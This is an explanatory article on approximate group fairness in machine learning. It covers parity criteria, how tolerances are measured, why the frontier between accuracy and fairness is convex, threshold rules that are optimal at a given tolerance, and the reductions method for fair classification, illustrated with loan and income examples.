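# Approximate group fairness: meeting parity constraints within a tolerance to reduce their accuracy cost

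## Group fairness criteria and what a tolerance means

Group fairness criteria are statistical tests of whether a decision rule treats groups of people, such as races or sexes, alike. They mostly apply to classifiers, which are rules, usually learned from past records, that sort cases into classes such as "approve" and "refuse". Each criterion compares a rate across groups, such as the share of each group that a bank approves, and holds when the rate is the same in every group. Exact equality is rarely attainable and can reduce accuracy, so most methods let the rates differ by up to a chosen amount, the tolerance. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024) knew of only one work that trained a model under a strict equality constraint. Most of the others they surveyed in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics* allowed some difference.

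### Loan decisions as an example

Lenders have used statistical systems for decades to predict whether an applicant will default, based on inputs such as credit history, income and employment. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) describes an unfair system as one that refuses a loan to someone who deserves it, or grants it at an interest rate so high that default becomes likely.

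*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) uses the standard notation for a loan example. Each past applicant has features $X$, a protected attribute $A$ (the characteristic, such as race, that defines the groups) and a true label $Y$. Let $Y=1$ mean that the applicant repaid and $Y=0$ that they defaulted. The classifier outputs a decision $\hat Y$, where $\hat Y=1$ means the lender grants the loan. Its error is the probability that $\hat Y \neq Y$, and its accuracy is one minus the error.

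A group's base rate, $P(Y=1 \mid A=a)$, is the share of its members who repay, and its selection rate, $P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=a)$, is the share who get the loan.

Deleting race from the inputs does not make the decisions independent of race, because other features, such as zip code, can stand in for it. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) rejects "fairness through unawareness" for this reason. The criteria below therefore apply to the classifier's outputs, regardless of which inputs it uses.

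### The four criteria

**Demographic parity** holds when selection rates are equal across groups:

$$P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=b) \quad \text{for all groups } a, b.$$

The true label does not appear in the formula. A lender can check demographic parity without knowing who repaid.

**Equalized odds**, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, makes the comparison separately among people with the same true label:

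$$P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=a, Y=y) = P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=b, Y=y) \quad \text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1.$$

For $y=1$, this means equal true positive rates, so people who would repay have the same chance of a loan regardless of group. For $y=0$, it means equal false positive rates, so people who would default also have the same chance of a loan regardless of group.

**Equal opportunity** keeps only the $y=1$ condition of equalized odds. Creditworthy applicants must have the same chance of approval in every group, but approval rates for applicants who would default can differ between groups.

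**Calibration** concerns the score behind a decision. Many classifiers first compute a score $R$ between 0 and 1 and then approve everyone above a threshold. The score is calibrated by group when

$$P(Y=1 \mid R=p, A=a) = p \quad \text{for every score } p \text{ and every group } a,$$

so that 70% of the applicants who score 0.7 repay, in each group. Calibration conditions on the classifier's own output, where the other criteria condition only on facts about the applicant. Agarwal and colleagues point out that their method, which handles the other three, cannot express it for this reason. When base rates differ, no score satisfies demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration together, and *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends such conflicts to criteria that hold only within tolerances.

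### Why exact parity can cost accuracy

Suppose a lender approved exactly the applicants who would repay, so that $\hat Y = Y$. Each group's selection rate would equal its base rate, so if base rates differed between groups, this perfect predictor would violate demographic parity. It would still satisfy equalized odds, because its true positive rate would be 1 and its false positive rate would be 0 in every group.

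A lender has two groups of 1,000 applicants, and 800 people in the first group and 600 in the second would repay a loan. If the lender could predict repayment perfectly, it would approve exactly those people. Exact demographic parity requires equal approval rates, so the lender would have to refuse 200 good applicants in the first group, approve 200 future defaulters in the second, or mix the two. Any of these means at least 200 wrong decisions out of 2,000, so accuracy can be at most 90%.

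Accuracy here means agreement with recorded labels, which affects how much a loss of accuracy should matter. Hardt and colleagues think the perfect predictor "can hardly be considered discriminatory", since it matches what actually happened. *Common fairness metrics*, a guide to the open-source fairness toolkit Fairlearn, describes two situations in which demographic parity makes more sense: when the data misrepresent the world, and when they correctly represent an unjust world. In the first situation, some of the 200 "errors" may be correct predictions.

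Another objection to demographic parity, separate from its effect on accuracy, is that a lender could choose carefully in one group and at random in the other, and still pass if it approves the same percentage of each group. Hardt and colleagues take this objection from earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others, and propose equalized odds in response.

Equalized odds also reduces accuracy when the predictor is imperfect, as all real ones are. Moving a group's approval threshold up and down changes its false positive and true positive rates, and plotting these pairs of rates gives the group's ROC curve. If the score is less informative about one group, that group's curve is lower. Equalized odds requires all groups to be at the same point on the plot, which must be attainable for every group, so the classifier can do no better on any group than on the one it predicts worst. Equal opportunity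 only fixes the height of the point (the true positive rate), so each group can stay on its own curve.

Hardt and colleagues measured this using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, comparing four racial groups. Their hypothetical lender makes money on applicants whose chance of avoiding default is above 82%. With no constraint, it sets the most profitable threshold for each group separately. Using a single threshold for all groups kept 99.3% of the unconstrained profit, while equal opportunity kept 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%.

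The order of the profit figures is more informative than their sizes, which depend on how the researchers weighted errors and defined default. They weighted a bad loan about four and a half times as heavily as a missed good one, and they counted falling 90 days behind on any account as a default. They chose that broad definition because it brings out the difference between equalized odds and equal opportunity; at the usual cutoff for prime loans, only about 2% of individual new loans would default. All three parity figures are for exact parity, so they don't show how much of the loss a lender would recover by stopping slightly short of it.

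### The relaxed constraint

A relaxed constraint replaces "equal" with "within $\varepsilon$". For demographic parity with two groups, the learner looks for the classifier with the lowest error among those that satisfy

$$\left| P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=a) - P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=b) \right| \le \varepsilon.$$

The left-hand side is the gap and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. Setting $\varepsilon=0$ requires exact parity, and a large enough $\varepsilon$ means the constraint has no effect. In the example above, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the perfect lender must reduce its 20-point gap by 15 points. To do this it makes 150 wrong decisions, compared with 200 under exact parity, and its accuracy is 92.5%.

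The same idea applies to numerical predictions. In *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026) bound the distance between the groups' whole distributions of predictions, because they find that requiring identical distributions can be too restrictive.

Solving the problem for every value of $\varepsilon$ gives the accuracy–fairness frontier, the curve of the lowest error achievable at each tolerance. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) plots this frontier using each classifier's accuracy and the absolute difference in selection rates.

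Equalized odds has two gaps, one in true positive rates and one in false positive rates, and Fairlearn reports the larger. With a tolerance, the groups don't have to share a single point on the ROC plot. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) uses linear programming to find the best set of points, one per group, that lie within the tolerance of each other.

A lender can also penalize the gap instead of limiting it. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) notes that an institution may be unable to meet a parity constraint exactly, and subtracts from the lender's utility a penalty equal to a weight $\lambda$ times a function that grows with the gap. At $\lambda=0$ the lender maximizes utility alone, and as $\lambda$ goes to infinity the solution approaches exact parity. A lender that sets a limit knows beforehand the largest gap it will accept but not how much utility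 it will lose, while one that sets $\lambda$ knows how it will trade utility against the gap but not how large the gap will be.

### Measuring the gap: differences, deviations and ratios

A tolerance of 5% means little unless we know which measure of disparity it limits. Three common measures are the difference between the groups' rates, each group's deviation from the overall rate, and the ratio of the lower rate to the higher. With more than two groups, the difference and the ratio usually compare the highest rate with the lowest.

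Differences and deviations convert through the sizes of the groups. Let two groups make up shares $w_a$ and $w_b$ of the applicants and have selection rates $p_a$ and $p_b$. The overall rate is $p = w_a p_a + w_b p_b$, and since the shares sum to one,

$$p_a - p = w_b\,(p_a - p_b).$$

If two groups are the same size, a 10-point difference between their rates puts each group 5 points from the overall rate. If one group is 90% of the applicants, the same difference puts the large group 1 point from the overall rate and the small group 9 points from it. A 5-point limit on deviations from the overall rate therefore permits a 10-point difference between equal groups, but only about 5.6 points with a 90–10 split. For any number of groups, a limit of $\varepsilon$ permits a difference of at most $2\varepsilon$, because the highest rate is at most $\varepsilon$ above the overall rate and the lowest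 is at most $\varepsilon$ below it.

Agarwal and colleagues express demographic parity as a limit on each group's deviation from the overall selection rate. Fairlearn, which implements their method, does the same, with a default limit of 0.01. This limit is easy to confuse with Fairlearn's measure of the demographic parity difference, which is the largest selection rate minus the smallest. A model trained with the default limit on two groups of equal size can have a difference of 0.02 and still satisfy the constraint.

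Ratios behave differently, because they depend on how high the rates are. Yeh and colleagues give the conversion:

$$1 - \text{ratio} = \frac{\text{difference}}{\text{larger rate}}.$$

Their example is a model that predicts reoffending, with false positive rates of 2% for Black defendants and 1% for white defendants. The difference of one percentage point sounds negligible, but the ratio is 0.5, meaning Black defendants are twice as likely to be falsely labeled high-risk. The table applies the measures to selection rates in two groups of equal size.

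| Selection rates | Difference | Deviation from overall rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 79% | 1 point | 0.5 points | 0.99 |
| 60% and 50% | 10 points | 5 points | 0.83 |
| 20% and 10% | 10 points | 5 points | 0.50 |
| 2% and 1% | 1 point | 0.5 points | 0.50 |

Since no rate exceeds 1, a ratio of at least 0.95 guarantees a difference of at most 0.05, but the converse is false, as the bottom row shows. Yeh and colleagues conclude that researchers should prefer ratios unless the application gives a reason not to. They also asked five sets of authors who had used differences for their reasons, and all five had simply followed earlier papers.

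The argument for ratios is persuasive for rare harms, but a ratio depends on which outcome is counted. If a lender approves 99% of one group and 98% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.99, while the ratio of refusal rates, 1% and 2%, is 0.5. The difference is one percentage point in both cases. A ratio tolerance is therefore incomplete until it specifies which outcome it counts, and the choice can decide whether the lender passes. The US four-fifths rule counts selections, treating a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact.

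All of these tolerances are absolute, meaning they don't depend on how unequal the classifier was to begin with. A relative tolerance, $\alpha$, caps the gap at a fraction of the gap an unconstrained model would have. If the unconstrained gap is 20 points, $\alpha = 0.25$ allows 5. *Set to Be Fair* (2025) calls a relative tolerance easier to interpret, on the grounds that people pick $\varepsilon$ empirically. A limit of a quarter of the unconstrained gap is easy to understand, but it still allows 15 points if the unconstrained gap was 60, so it guarantees improvement but not a particular level of equality.

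### Two meanings of "relaxed"

The literature also uses "relaxation" to mean replacing a fairness measure with a formula that is easier to optimize, which is different from allowing a tolerance. Many methods do this because a selection rate, the share of applicants whose scores clear a threshold, jumps when a score crosses the threshold and is flat everywhere else. It therefore usually does not show which small changes to a model would improve it, and many training methods work by making such changes. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) describes two such formulas. The linear one replaces the yes-or-no decision with the raw score $f(x)$, and the convex–concave one replaces it with $\min(0, f(x))$.

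The linear formula can give a gap of zero even when selection rates differ. Suppose the lender approves anyone with a score above zero. Four applicants in one group score 3, −1, −1 and −1, and four in the other score 1, 1, −1 and −1. Both groups average zero, so the formula gives a gap of zero, but the lender approves 25% of the first group and 50% of the second.

The two kinds of relaxation often occur together. A method may hold the linear formula within a limit $\tau$, which can be mistaken for a tolerance on the gap. When Agarwal and colleagues criticize earlier methods for "relaxing" fairness definitions, they mean the use of easier formulas, while Yeh and colleagues use the word for slack. Hardt and colleagues use it in a third sense, calling equal opportunity a relaxation of equalized odds because it drops one of the two conditions. It is clearer to keep "relaxed constraint" for a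 limit on the true gap and to call the easier formula a "substitute constraint".

### Three views of parity constraints

People who accept all of these definitions still disagree about how a lender should use them. Some think it should meet parity within a tolerance, because allowing a small gap may recover much of the lost accuracy. Others want parity met exactly and see any positive tolerance as permission to disadvantage some group. Opponents of parity constraints think the lender should estimate each applicant's risk as well as it can and apply the same standard to everyone, even if the resulting rates differ between groups.

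## The case for a tolerance: the last part of parity costs the most

People who favor a tolerance want a lender to narrow the gap between groups but stop before it reaches zero, because they expect closing the last few points to reduce accuracy more than closing the earlier ones. In *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024), Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban warn that perfect fairness may require "a large sacrifice of accuracy". In *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026), Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues call exact demographic parity "often too rigid" for numerical predictions. In *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025), Yang, Huang and Chang regard approximate fairness as more practical. These remarks motivate mathematical work, and they are supported by a theorem about the shape of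 the accuracy–fairness frontier and by some experiments.

### A proposal for criminal justice

Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, apply the idea to tools that predict whether someone will reoffend. A false negative is a person whom the tool labels low-risk and who then reoffends. A group's false negative rate is the share of its reoffenders whom the tool misses in this way. Wu and colleagues want the tool with the lowest weighted total of errors that also satisfies

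$$|FN_a - FN_b| \le \tau \quad \text{for every pair of groups } a, b,$$

where $FN_a$ is the false negative rate in group $a$ and $\tau$ is a small tolerance, such as 5 percentage points. Since a false negative rate is one minus a true positive rate, this is equal opportunity with a tolerance.

The argument for a tolerance $\tau$ is that a designer can always find a solution by adjusting it, and that accuracy can be higher because the constraint is looser. The first benefit matters most in small groups. If 7 people in one group reoffend and 10 in another, the false negative rates are multiples of 1/7 and 1/10, so they can be equal only if the tool misses nobody or everybody. With a 5-percentage-point tolerance, the tool could miss 2 of the 7 (29%) and 3 of the 10 (30%). Randomizing some decisions would also solve the problem, but then chance would decide some people's cases.

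The second benefit follows from the definitions. Every classifier that meets exact parity also meets the looser limit, so the best achievable accuracy can't fall. Wu and colleagues ran no experiments and don't estimate how much accuracy would rise. Their final formula needs a repair because it counts only false negatives, so a tool that labeled everyone high-risk would score perfectly. An earlier formula in the paper also counts false positives and gives each kind of error its own weight. Wu and colleagues think justifying these weights openly would help the public trust the tool.

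Wu and colleagues also raise an objection to their own proposal. Designers may well know which group is worse off. If a bank wrongly refuses Black applicants more often than white ones, a 5-point tolerance lets it continue to do so. If the bank instead uses the 5 points in Black applicants' favor, they expect a legal controversy over race-based affirmative action. Maximizing accuracy leads to the first outcome when a single gap exceeds the tolerance, because the most accurate solution shrinks the gap only to the limit and the same group remains worse off.

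### Why the cheapest changes come first

Let $\eta$ be the probability that an applicant will repay, given everything the lender knows. Approving the applicant is a mistake with probability $1-\eta$, and refusing is a mistake with probability $\eta$, so the most accurate rule approves everyone above 1/2. Reversing one of this rule's decisions adds

$$|\eta - (1-\eta)| = |2\eta - 1|$$

expected errors. Refusing someone with a 60% chance of repaying adds 0.2 errors, while refusing someone with a 90% chance adds 0.8.

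Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, show that a fair classifier's loss of accuracy is the sum of the expected losses from each changed decision, divided by the size of the population. A lender that wants to narrow a gap with little loss of accuracy should therefore start with the people it is least sure about. Chen and colleagues cite research on university admissions, where narrowing the gender gap typically disadvantaged applicants with borderline academic ability.

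Suppose that a lender has 100 applicants in each of two groups, and can sort them by their chance of repaying.

| Group | Applicants | Chance of repaying | Most accurate decision | Expected errors | Errors added per reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.9 | Approve | 4 | 0.8 |
| A | 30 | 0.6 | Approve | 12 | 0.2 |
| A | 30 | 0.2 | Refuse | 6 | 0.6 |
| B | 20 | 0.9 | Approve | 2 | 0.8 |
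| B | 10 | 0.4 | Refuse | 4 | 0.2 |
| B | 70 | 0.1 | Refuse | 7 | 0.8 |

With no constraint, the lender approves 70% of group A and 20% of group B, and expects 35 errors in 200 decisions. Refusing one more person in A or approving one more in B narrows the 50-point gap by one point. The reversals that add the fewest errors are refusing the 30 people in A at 0.6 and approving the 10 people in B at 0.4. Together, these 40 reversals add 8 expected errors and leave selection rates of 40% and 30%. Closing the rest of the gap requires reversing decisions for people at 0.9 in A or 0.1 in B, and each of those reversals adds 0.8 expected errors.

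| Tolerance | Decisions reversed | Expected errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 0 | 35 | 82.5% |
| 30 points | 20 | 39 | 80.5% |
| 10 points | 40 | 43 | 78.5% |
| 5 points | 45 | 47 | 76.5% |
| 0 (exact parity) | 50 | 51 | 74.5% |

Closing the first 40 points of the gap adds 8 errors, and closing the last 10 adds another 8. A lender that stops at a 10-point tolerance removes four-fifths of the gap with half the added errors of exact parity.

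In this example, the number of errors added per point changes abruptly, but a more general argument shows that it never falls as the gap closes. The best classifier at a tolerance of 20 points makes 41 errors here, and the best at zero makes 51. The lender can toss a coin for each applicant to decide which of the two to use. This randomized classifier has a gap of at most 10 points and makes 46 errors on average. The best classifier at a 10-point tolerance must do at least as well, and here it makes 43 errors. The same reasoning works for any two points on the frontier, so the frontier never rises above the straight line between them, which means it is convex.

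Menon and Williamson proved convexity for a family of measures that includes the difference in selection rates. Their work appeared as a preprint, *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017), and then as *The cost of fairness in binary classification* (2018). Zeng and colleagues proved convexity for every linear measure. A measure is linear if mixing two classifiers mixes their signed gaps in the same proportions, as it does for demographic parity and equal opportunity.

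### When the curve is nearly straight

A straight line is also convex, so the theorem guarantees only that the last points of parity account for at least their proportional share of the accuracy cost. Menon and Williamson give an example in which the features determine each label with certainty, and the frontier is straight wherever there is a trade-off. The same was true of the perfect lender in the previous section, where a tolerance of a quarter of the gap saved exactly a quarter of the accuracy cost. When every $\eta$ is 0 or 1, there are no borderline applicants whose decisions can be changed first. When Menon and Williamson replaced the certain labels with probabilities that rose gradually, the frontier curved.

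The strength of the argument also depends on the criterion. In the example with 200 applicants, the unconstrained lender expects to refuse 6 of the 60 people in group A who would repay and 11 of the 29 in group B, giving false negative rates of 10% and 38%, a gap of about 28 points. Approving the 10 borderline people in B adds 2 errors and cuts the gap to about 14 points. Refusing about 14 of the borderline people in A closes the rest and adds another 2.8 errors. Exact equal opportunity therefore adds 4.8 errors, compared with 16 for exact demographic parity. The last 10 points are 36% of the gap and account for 41% of the added errors, so a 10-point tolerance avoids only slightly more than its proportional share. Wu and colleagues want to relax equal opportunity, which the lender in this example can meet without reversing any confident decisions.

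For ratios, the argument can fail. Menon and Williamson caution that their proof doesn't cover the ratio of selection rates, and the example of the same 200 applicants shows why. Once the lender has approved the 10 borderline people in B, it can raise the ratio by refusing borderline people in A. Refusing 10 of them lowers A's selection rate from 70% to 60% while B's stays at 30%, which raises the ratio from 0.43 to 0.5. Refusing 10 more raises it to 0.6, and refusing the last 10 raises it to 0.75. Each step adds 2 expected errors but improves the ratio by more than the step before. After that, the number of added errors per unit of improvement rises again, because only confident decisions remain. Meeting the four-fifths rule takes selection rates of 40% and 32%, with 44.6 expected errors.

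Removing some of the gap may also leave accuracy unchanged. Menon and Williamson measure how closely the features that predict the label match those that predict group membership. When they match poorly, the most accurate classifier already has a small gap, so a constraint reduces accuracy only if its tolerance is smaller than that gap.

### The best rule for a given tolerance

At a 10-point tolerance, the lender in the example approves people in group A only if their chance of repaying is 0.9, but approves people in group B if theirs is at least 0.4. Whenever the lender may use group membership, the best rule likewise estimates each person's $\eta$ and applies a separate threshold to each group. Menon and Williamson knew of no earlier work that derived the best classifier for approximate criteria.

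Zeng and colleagues give the thresholds explicitly. For demographic parity with two groups, let group $a$ have the higher selection rate, and let $p_a$ and $p_b$ be the groups' shares of all applicants. The lender approves a person when

$$\eta > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{t}{2p_a} \ \text{ in group } a, \qquad \eta > \frac{1}{2} - \frac{t}{2p_b} \ \text{ in group } b.$$

The number $t$ is zero if the unconstrained gap is within the tolerance. Otherwise, it is the smallest value that reduces the gap to the tolerance. The smaller group's threshold moves further because reversing one decision changes a smaller group's selection rate more.

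$t$ is also the Lagrange multiplier, the reduction in the lender's error rate per unit of extra tolerance. In the example, closing the first 40 points of the gap adds 8 errors in 200, or 4 percentage points, so $t$ is 0.1 and the thresholds are 0.6 and 0.4. Closing the last 10 points adds another 4 percentage points, so $t$ is 0.4 and the thresholds are 0.9 and 0.1.

Many applicants are exactly at those last thresholds, and the formula alone doesn't determine whether the lender approves them. The lender can reach exact parity by refusing 10 of the 40 strong applicants in A, which gives both groups a selection rate of 30%, or by approving 10 of the 70 weak applicants in B, which gives both a rate of 40%. It expects 51 errors either way, so neither option is better for accuracy. In both cases it would have to choose among tied applicants by lot or by some other rule.

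If the lender can't use group membership in its decisions, it has to rely on the probability that each applicant belongs to each group. Chen and colleagues give every applicant a bias score, which is how much reversing the decision on that applicant would change the gap, divided by the errors the reversal would add. For demographic parity, the lender reverses the decisions with the highest scores until the gap is within the tolerance. With two groups of equal size, refusing someone who has a 75% chance of belonging to A closes the gap by half as much as refusing someone known to belong to A. The lender therefore needs more reversals for the same improvement, so parity reduces accuracy more. When group membership is known, the method is equivalent to using the group thresholds above.

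Equalized odds has two gaps, so each person has two bias scores. The best rule reverses a decision when a weighted sum of the two scores is high enough, so it does not reverse decisions in a fixed order. On simulated data, Chen and colleagues found people whose decisions the best rule reversed at a tolerance of 0.15 but restored at 0.01. The frontier is still convex because the coin-toss argument applies to both gaps at once.

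Yang and colleagues extend the thresholds to several protected attributes. They treat every combination as its own group, so that two races and two sexes make four groups, and limit how far each group's rate may be from the overall rate. For demographic parity, their rule simplifies to approving a member of group $s$ when

$$\eta > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\lambda_s}{p_s} - \sum_m \lambda_m,$$

where $p_s$ is the group's share of the population and each $\lambda_m$ is the net price on group $m$'s limits, which can be negative. The best rule for a ratio tolerance also consists of group thresholds, but the tolerance itself then appears in the formula.

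All these results assume the lender knows the true probabilities. In practice, it has to estimate them or train a constrained classifier directly, for example by reweighting the training examples.

### Numerical predictions

Lenders also predict quantities such as income, and for these the accuracy lost to parity can follow an exact formula. Wang and colleagues set the tolerance on the Wasserstein distance between the groups' distributions of predictions. This distance is based on the absolute differences between the two groups' predictions at each percentile, such as the difference between their medians. $W_1$ is the average of these differences, $W_2$ is their root mean square, and $W_\infty$ is the largest of them.

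Let $\Delta^*(u)$ be the original difference between the groups at percentile $u$, let $D$ be its root mean square, and let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the groups' shares of the population. The learner replaces the original predictions with new ones that differ by $\Delta(u)$. Wang and colleagues show that the added squared error splits into two parts:

$$\|\bar Q^* - \bar Q\|^2 + r_1 r_2 \,\|\Delta^* - \Delta\|^2.$$

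Here $\bar Q^*$ and $\bar Q$ are the weighted averages of the two groups' predictions at each percentile, before and after the change, and $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the average square over all percentiles. The fairness constraint limits only $\Delta$, so the learner leaves the weighted average unchanged and the first part is zero.

Under a $W_2$ tolerance of $\varepsilon < D$, the closest permitted $\Delta$ is the original difference scaled down to size, $\Delta = (\varepsilon/D)\,\Delta^*$. Then $\Delta^* - \Delta = (1-\varepsilon/D)\,\Delta^*$, whose root mean square is $D-\varepsilon$, so the added squared error is

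$$r_1 r_2\,(D-\varepsilon)^2.$$

Exact parity increases mean squared error by $r_1 r_2 D^2$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the groups' shares of the population and $D$ is the distance between their prediction distributions. Halving that distance increases the error by only a quarter as much. Suppose that predicted incomes in two groups of equal size differ by \$10,000 at every percentile. Exact parity moves each prediction by \$5,000, while a \$5,000 tolerance moves each by \$2,500 and so adds a quarter of the squared error. The result depends on measuring accuracy by squared error, which penalizes one large change more than two changes of half the size.

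Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*, had found an equivalent law for a relative tolerance. If a model may keep a fraction $\alpha$ of its original unfairness, its added error is $(1-\sqrt{\alpha})^2$ of the error that exact parity would add. With $\alpha = 1/2$ this is about 8.6%, much less than a quarter, because they measure unfairness by squared distance. Halving the squared distance shrinks the distance itself by only 29%. Halving the distance means $\alpha = 1/4$, which gives a quarter again. To compare claims about the added error from halving unfairness, we therefore need to know which quantity was halved.

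The choice of distance also determines which people's predictions change. Suppose two equal groups' predicted incomes differ by \$2,000 throughout the lower half of the distribution and by \$6,000 throughout the upper half. The table shows the best solution when each distance must fall by half. The last column is in squared thousands of dollars.

| Constraint | Difference in lower half | Difference in upper half | Added squared error |
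|---|---|---|---|
| None | \$2,000 | \$6,000 | 0 |
| Half of $W_1$ | \$0 | \$4,000 | 1.00 |
| Half of $W_2$ | \$1,000 | \$3,000 | 1.25 |
| Half of $W_\infty$ | \$2,000 | \$3,000 | 1.13 |
| Exact parity | \$0 | \$0 | 5.00 |

The $W_1$ rule, soft-thresholding, subtracts the same amount from every difference and sets the small ones to zero. The $W_2$ rule shrinks all differences by the same proportion. The $W_\infty$ rule, clipping, caps the large differences and leaves the rest unchanged. All three lose at most a quarter as much accuracy as exact parity does here, but the poorer half of the disadvantaged group gains nothing under clipping and reaches full parity under soft-thresholding.

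Generali Lince and colleagues find a similar contrast when they penalize the gap instead of limiting it. A squared $W_2$ penalty spreads the adjustment across everyone. They also consider a penalty on the total variation distance, which counts how many people's predictions would have to change for the groups to match, regardless of how much. With this penalty, the best solution pairs people across the groups and gives both the same prediction if their predictions are close enough that the loss of accuracy stays below a fixed threshold. The other pairs keep their original predictions. Generali Lince and colleagues think the choice of penalty reflects different philosophies of fairness. That choice could matter more to the people affected than the size of the tolerance.

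### Simulations and California incomes

Wang and colleagues tested their rules in 50 simulations, each with 2,000 people drawn from two equally common groups. Each person had five features, two of which affected the outcome differently in each group. With a $W_2$ tolerance of half the original distance, the squared error rose by about a quarter as much as under exact parity, as the formula predicts. The pattern was the same when they added another difference between the groups at the top of the distribution. In that version, clipping left about 62% of percentiles unchanged in a representative run.

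A simulation with three groups also came close to the prediction. Allowing half the original distance between groups recovered 74.7% of the accuracy gap between exact parity and the loosest setting. The groups made up about 20%, 29% and 51% of the sample used to set the adjustment, and the smallest group's predictions moved almost three times as far as the largest group's. In the two-group formula, the smaller group also moves further, because each group moves in proportion to the other group's share. If one group is 90% of the population and the original distance is \$10,000, exact parity moves the large group's predictions by \$1,000 and the small group's by \$9,000.

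The advantage of a tolerance was smaller in a simulated classification task, where no such formula applies. A tolerance of 57% of the original gap reduced the gap on new data by 35% and lowered accuracy by 2.1 percentage points. A tolerance of zero reduced the gap by 83% and lowered accuracy by 6.5 points. The looser tolerance therefore achieved about 42% of the gap reduction with 32% of the accuracy loss.

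For real data, Wang and colleagues used 207,019 adults in California from a 2018 census survey. They predicted the logarithm of income from nine features, including age, education, occupation and weekly hours, and compared white with non-white adults. The features did not include race, but the adjustment made after prediction does use it. They measured accuracy by $R^2$, the share of the variation in outcomes that a model explains.

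At a tolerance of about 48% of the original distance, the $W_2$ rule recovered 61.4% of the $R^2$ lost under exact parity, and the $W_1$ rule recovered 61.6%. The formula predicts about 73% for $W_2$. Part of the shortfall arises because any active constraint requires rebuilding each prediction from its estimated rank, which slightly reduces accuracy. The unconstrained model skips this step, so $R^2$ jumps by 0.0008 between the loosest active tolerance and no constraint, where the formula predicts almost no change. Without that jump, the $W_2$ rule recovers about 68.5% of the loss.

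However, exact parity lowered $R^2$ by only 0.0078, from 0.5817 to about 0.574, and removed more than 90% of the gap on new data. The tolerance saved less than 0.005 of $R^2$ and left about half the gap in place. Under the formula, the loss from exact parity grows with the square of the original distance between the groups' predictions, which may explain why a tolerance saves little when those predictions are already close. With white, Black and Asian adults as three separate groups, exact parity lowered $R^2$ by 0.0099. The results come from a single split of the data, and the model treated the numerical codes for categories such as occupation as quantities, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

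## Solving the relaxed problem by cost-sensitive classification

An ordinary training routine, such as one that fits decision trees, can learn a classifier from past records without being given anyone's true chance of repaying. Agarwal and colleagues found a way to meet a relaxed constraint by running such a routine many times with different costs attached to the examples. This is a reduction, which solves a hard learning problem by repeatedly calling a solver for a simpler one. The simpler problem is cost-sensitive classification, in which each example has its own cost for each possible prediction. The solver doesn't need the fairness criterion or anyone's group as input.

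### Parity as linear constraints

The method handles any criterion that fits the form

$$M\mu(h) \le c.$$

Here $\mu(h)$ is a list of averages for the classifier $h$, such as its selection rate in each group. Each row of the matrix $M$ combines these averages into one quantity, and the matching entry of $c$ is the limit on that quantity. For demographic parity with groups A and B, the list holds the selection rates $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ and the overall rate $\mu_\star$:

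$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\-1&0&1\\0&1&-1\\0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\mu_A\\ \mu_B\\ \mu_\star\end{pmatrix}\le\begin{pmatrix}\varepsilon\\ \varepsilon\\ \varepsilon\\ \varepsilon\end{pmatrix}.$$

The limits apply to each group's deviation from the overall rate, not to the gap between groups. In the earlier example with 100 applicants per group, the unconstrained lender approves 70% of A, 20% of B and 45% of everyone. The four left-hand sides are 0.25, −0.25, −0.25 and 0.25, so the lender breaks the first and last limits. Equalized odds works the same way, with eight rows for two groups.

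Because each row has its own limit, a tolerance can apply in only one direction. Setting the first and last limits to 0 and the others to 0.05 would let the lender favor group B slightly but never group A. Wu and colleagues worried that designers often know which group a tolerance will favor. Separate limits require the designer to state which group may be favored, though they don't determine which group it should be.

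### Randomized classifiers and prices

Agarwal and colleagues look for a randomized classifier $Q$, which draws a classifier $h$ with probability $Q(h)$ for each decision. Its error and its selection rates are weighted averages of those of the classifiers it draws from. The problem is then

$$\min_Q \ \mathrm{err}(Q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad M\mu(Q) \le c.$$

An ordinary classifier is the special case that puts all the probability on one $h$, so allowing randomization can't raise the lowest achievable error. The method uses rates measured on the training data and loosens the limits slightly, from $c$ to $\hat c$, to allow for sampling error.

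The next step replaces the limits with prices. Each constraint $k$ gets a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda_k \ge 0$, and the Lagrangian adds the priced violations to the error:

$$L(Q,\lambda) = \mathrm{err}(Q) + \sum_k \lambda_k\,\big[(M\mu(Q))_k - \hat c_k\big].$$

Demographic parity gives each group $a$ two prices, one for selecting too many of its members and one for selecting too few. Only their difference, $\lambda_a$, affects which classifier is best. A group's selection rate is the share of all applicants who are in the group and get approved, divided by the group's share $p_a$. Substituting this into the Lagrangian shows that every approval in group $a$ adds a fixed amount to the total, on top of any error:

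$$\delta_a = \frac{\lambda_a}{p_a} - \sum_{a'} \lambda_{a'}.$$

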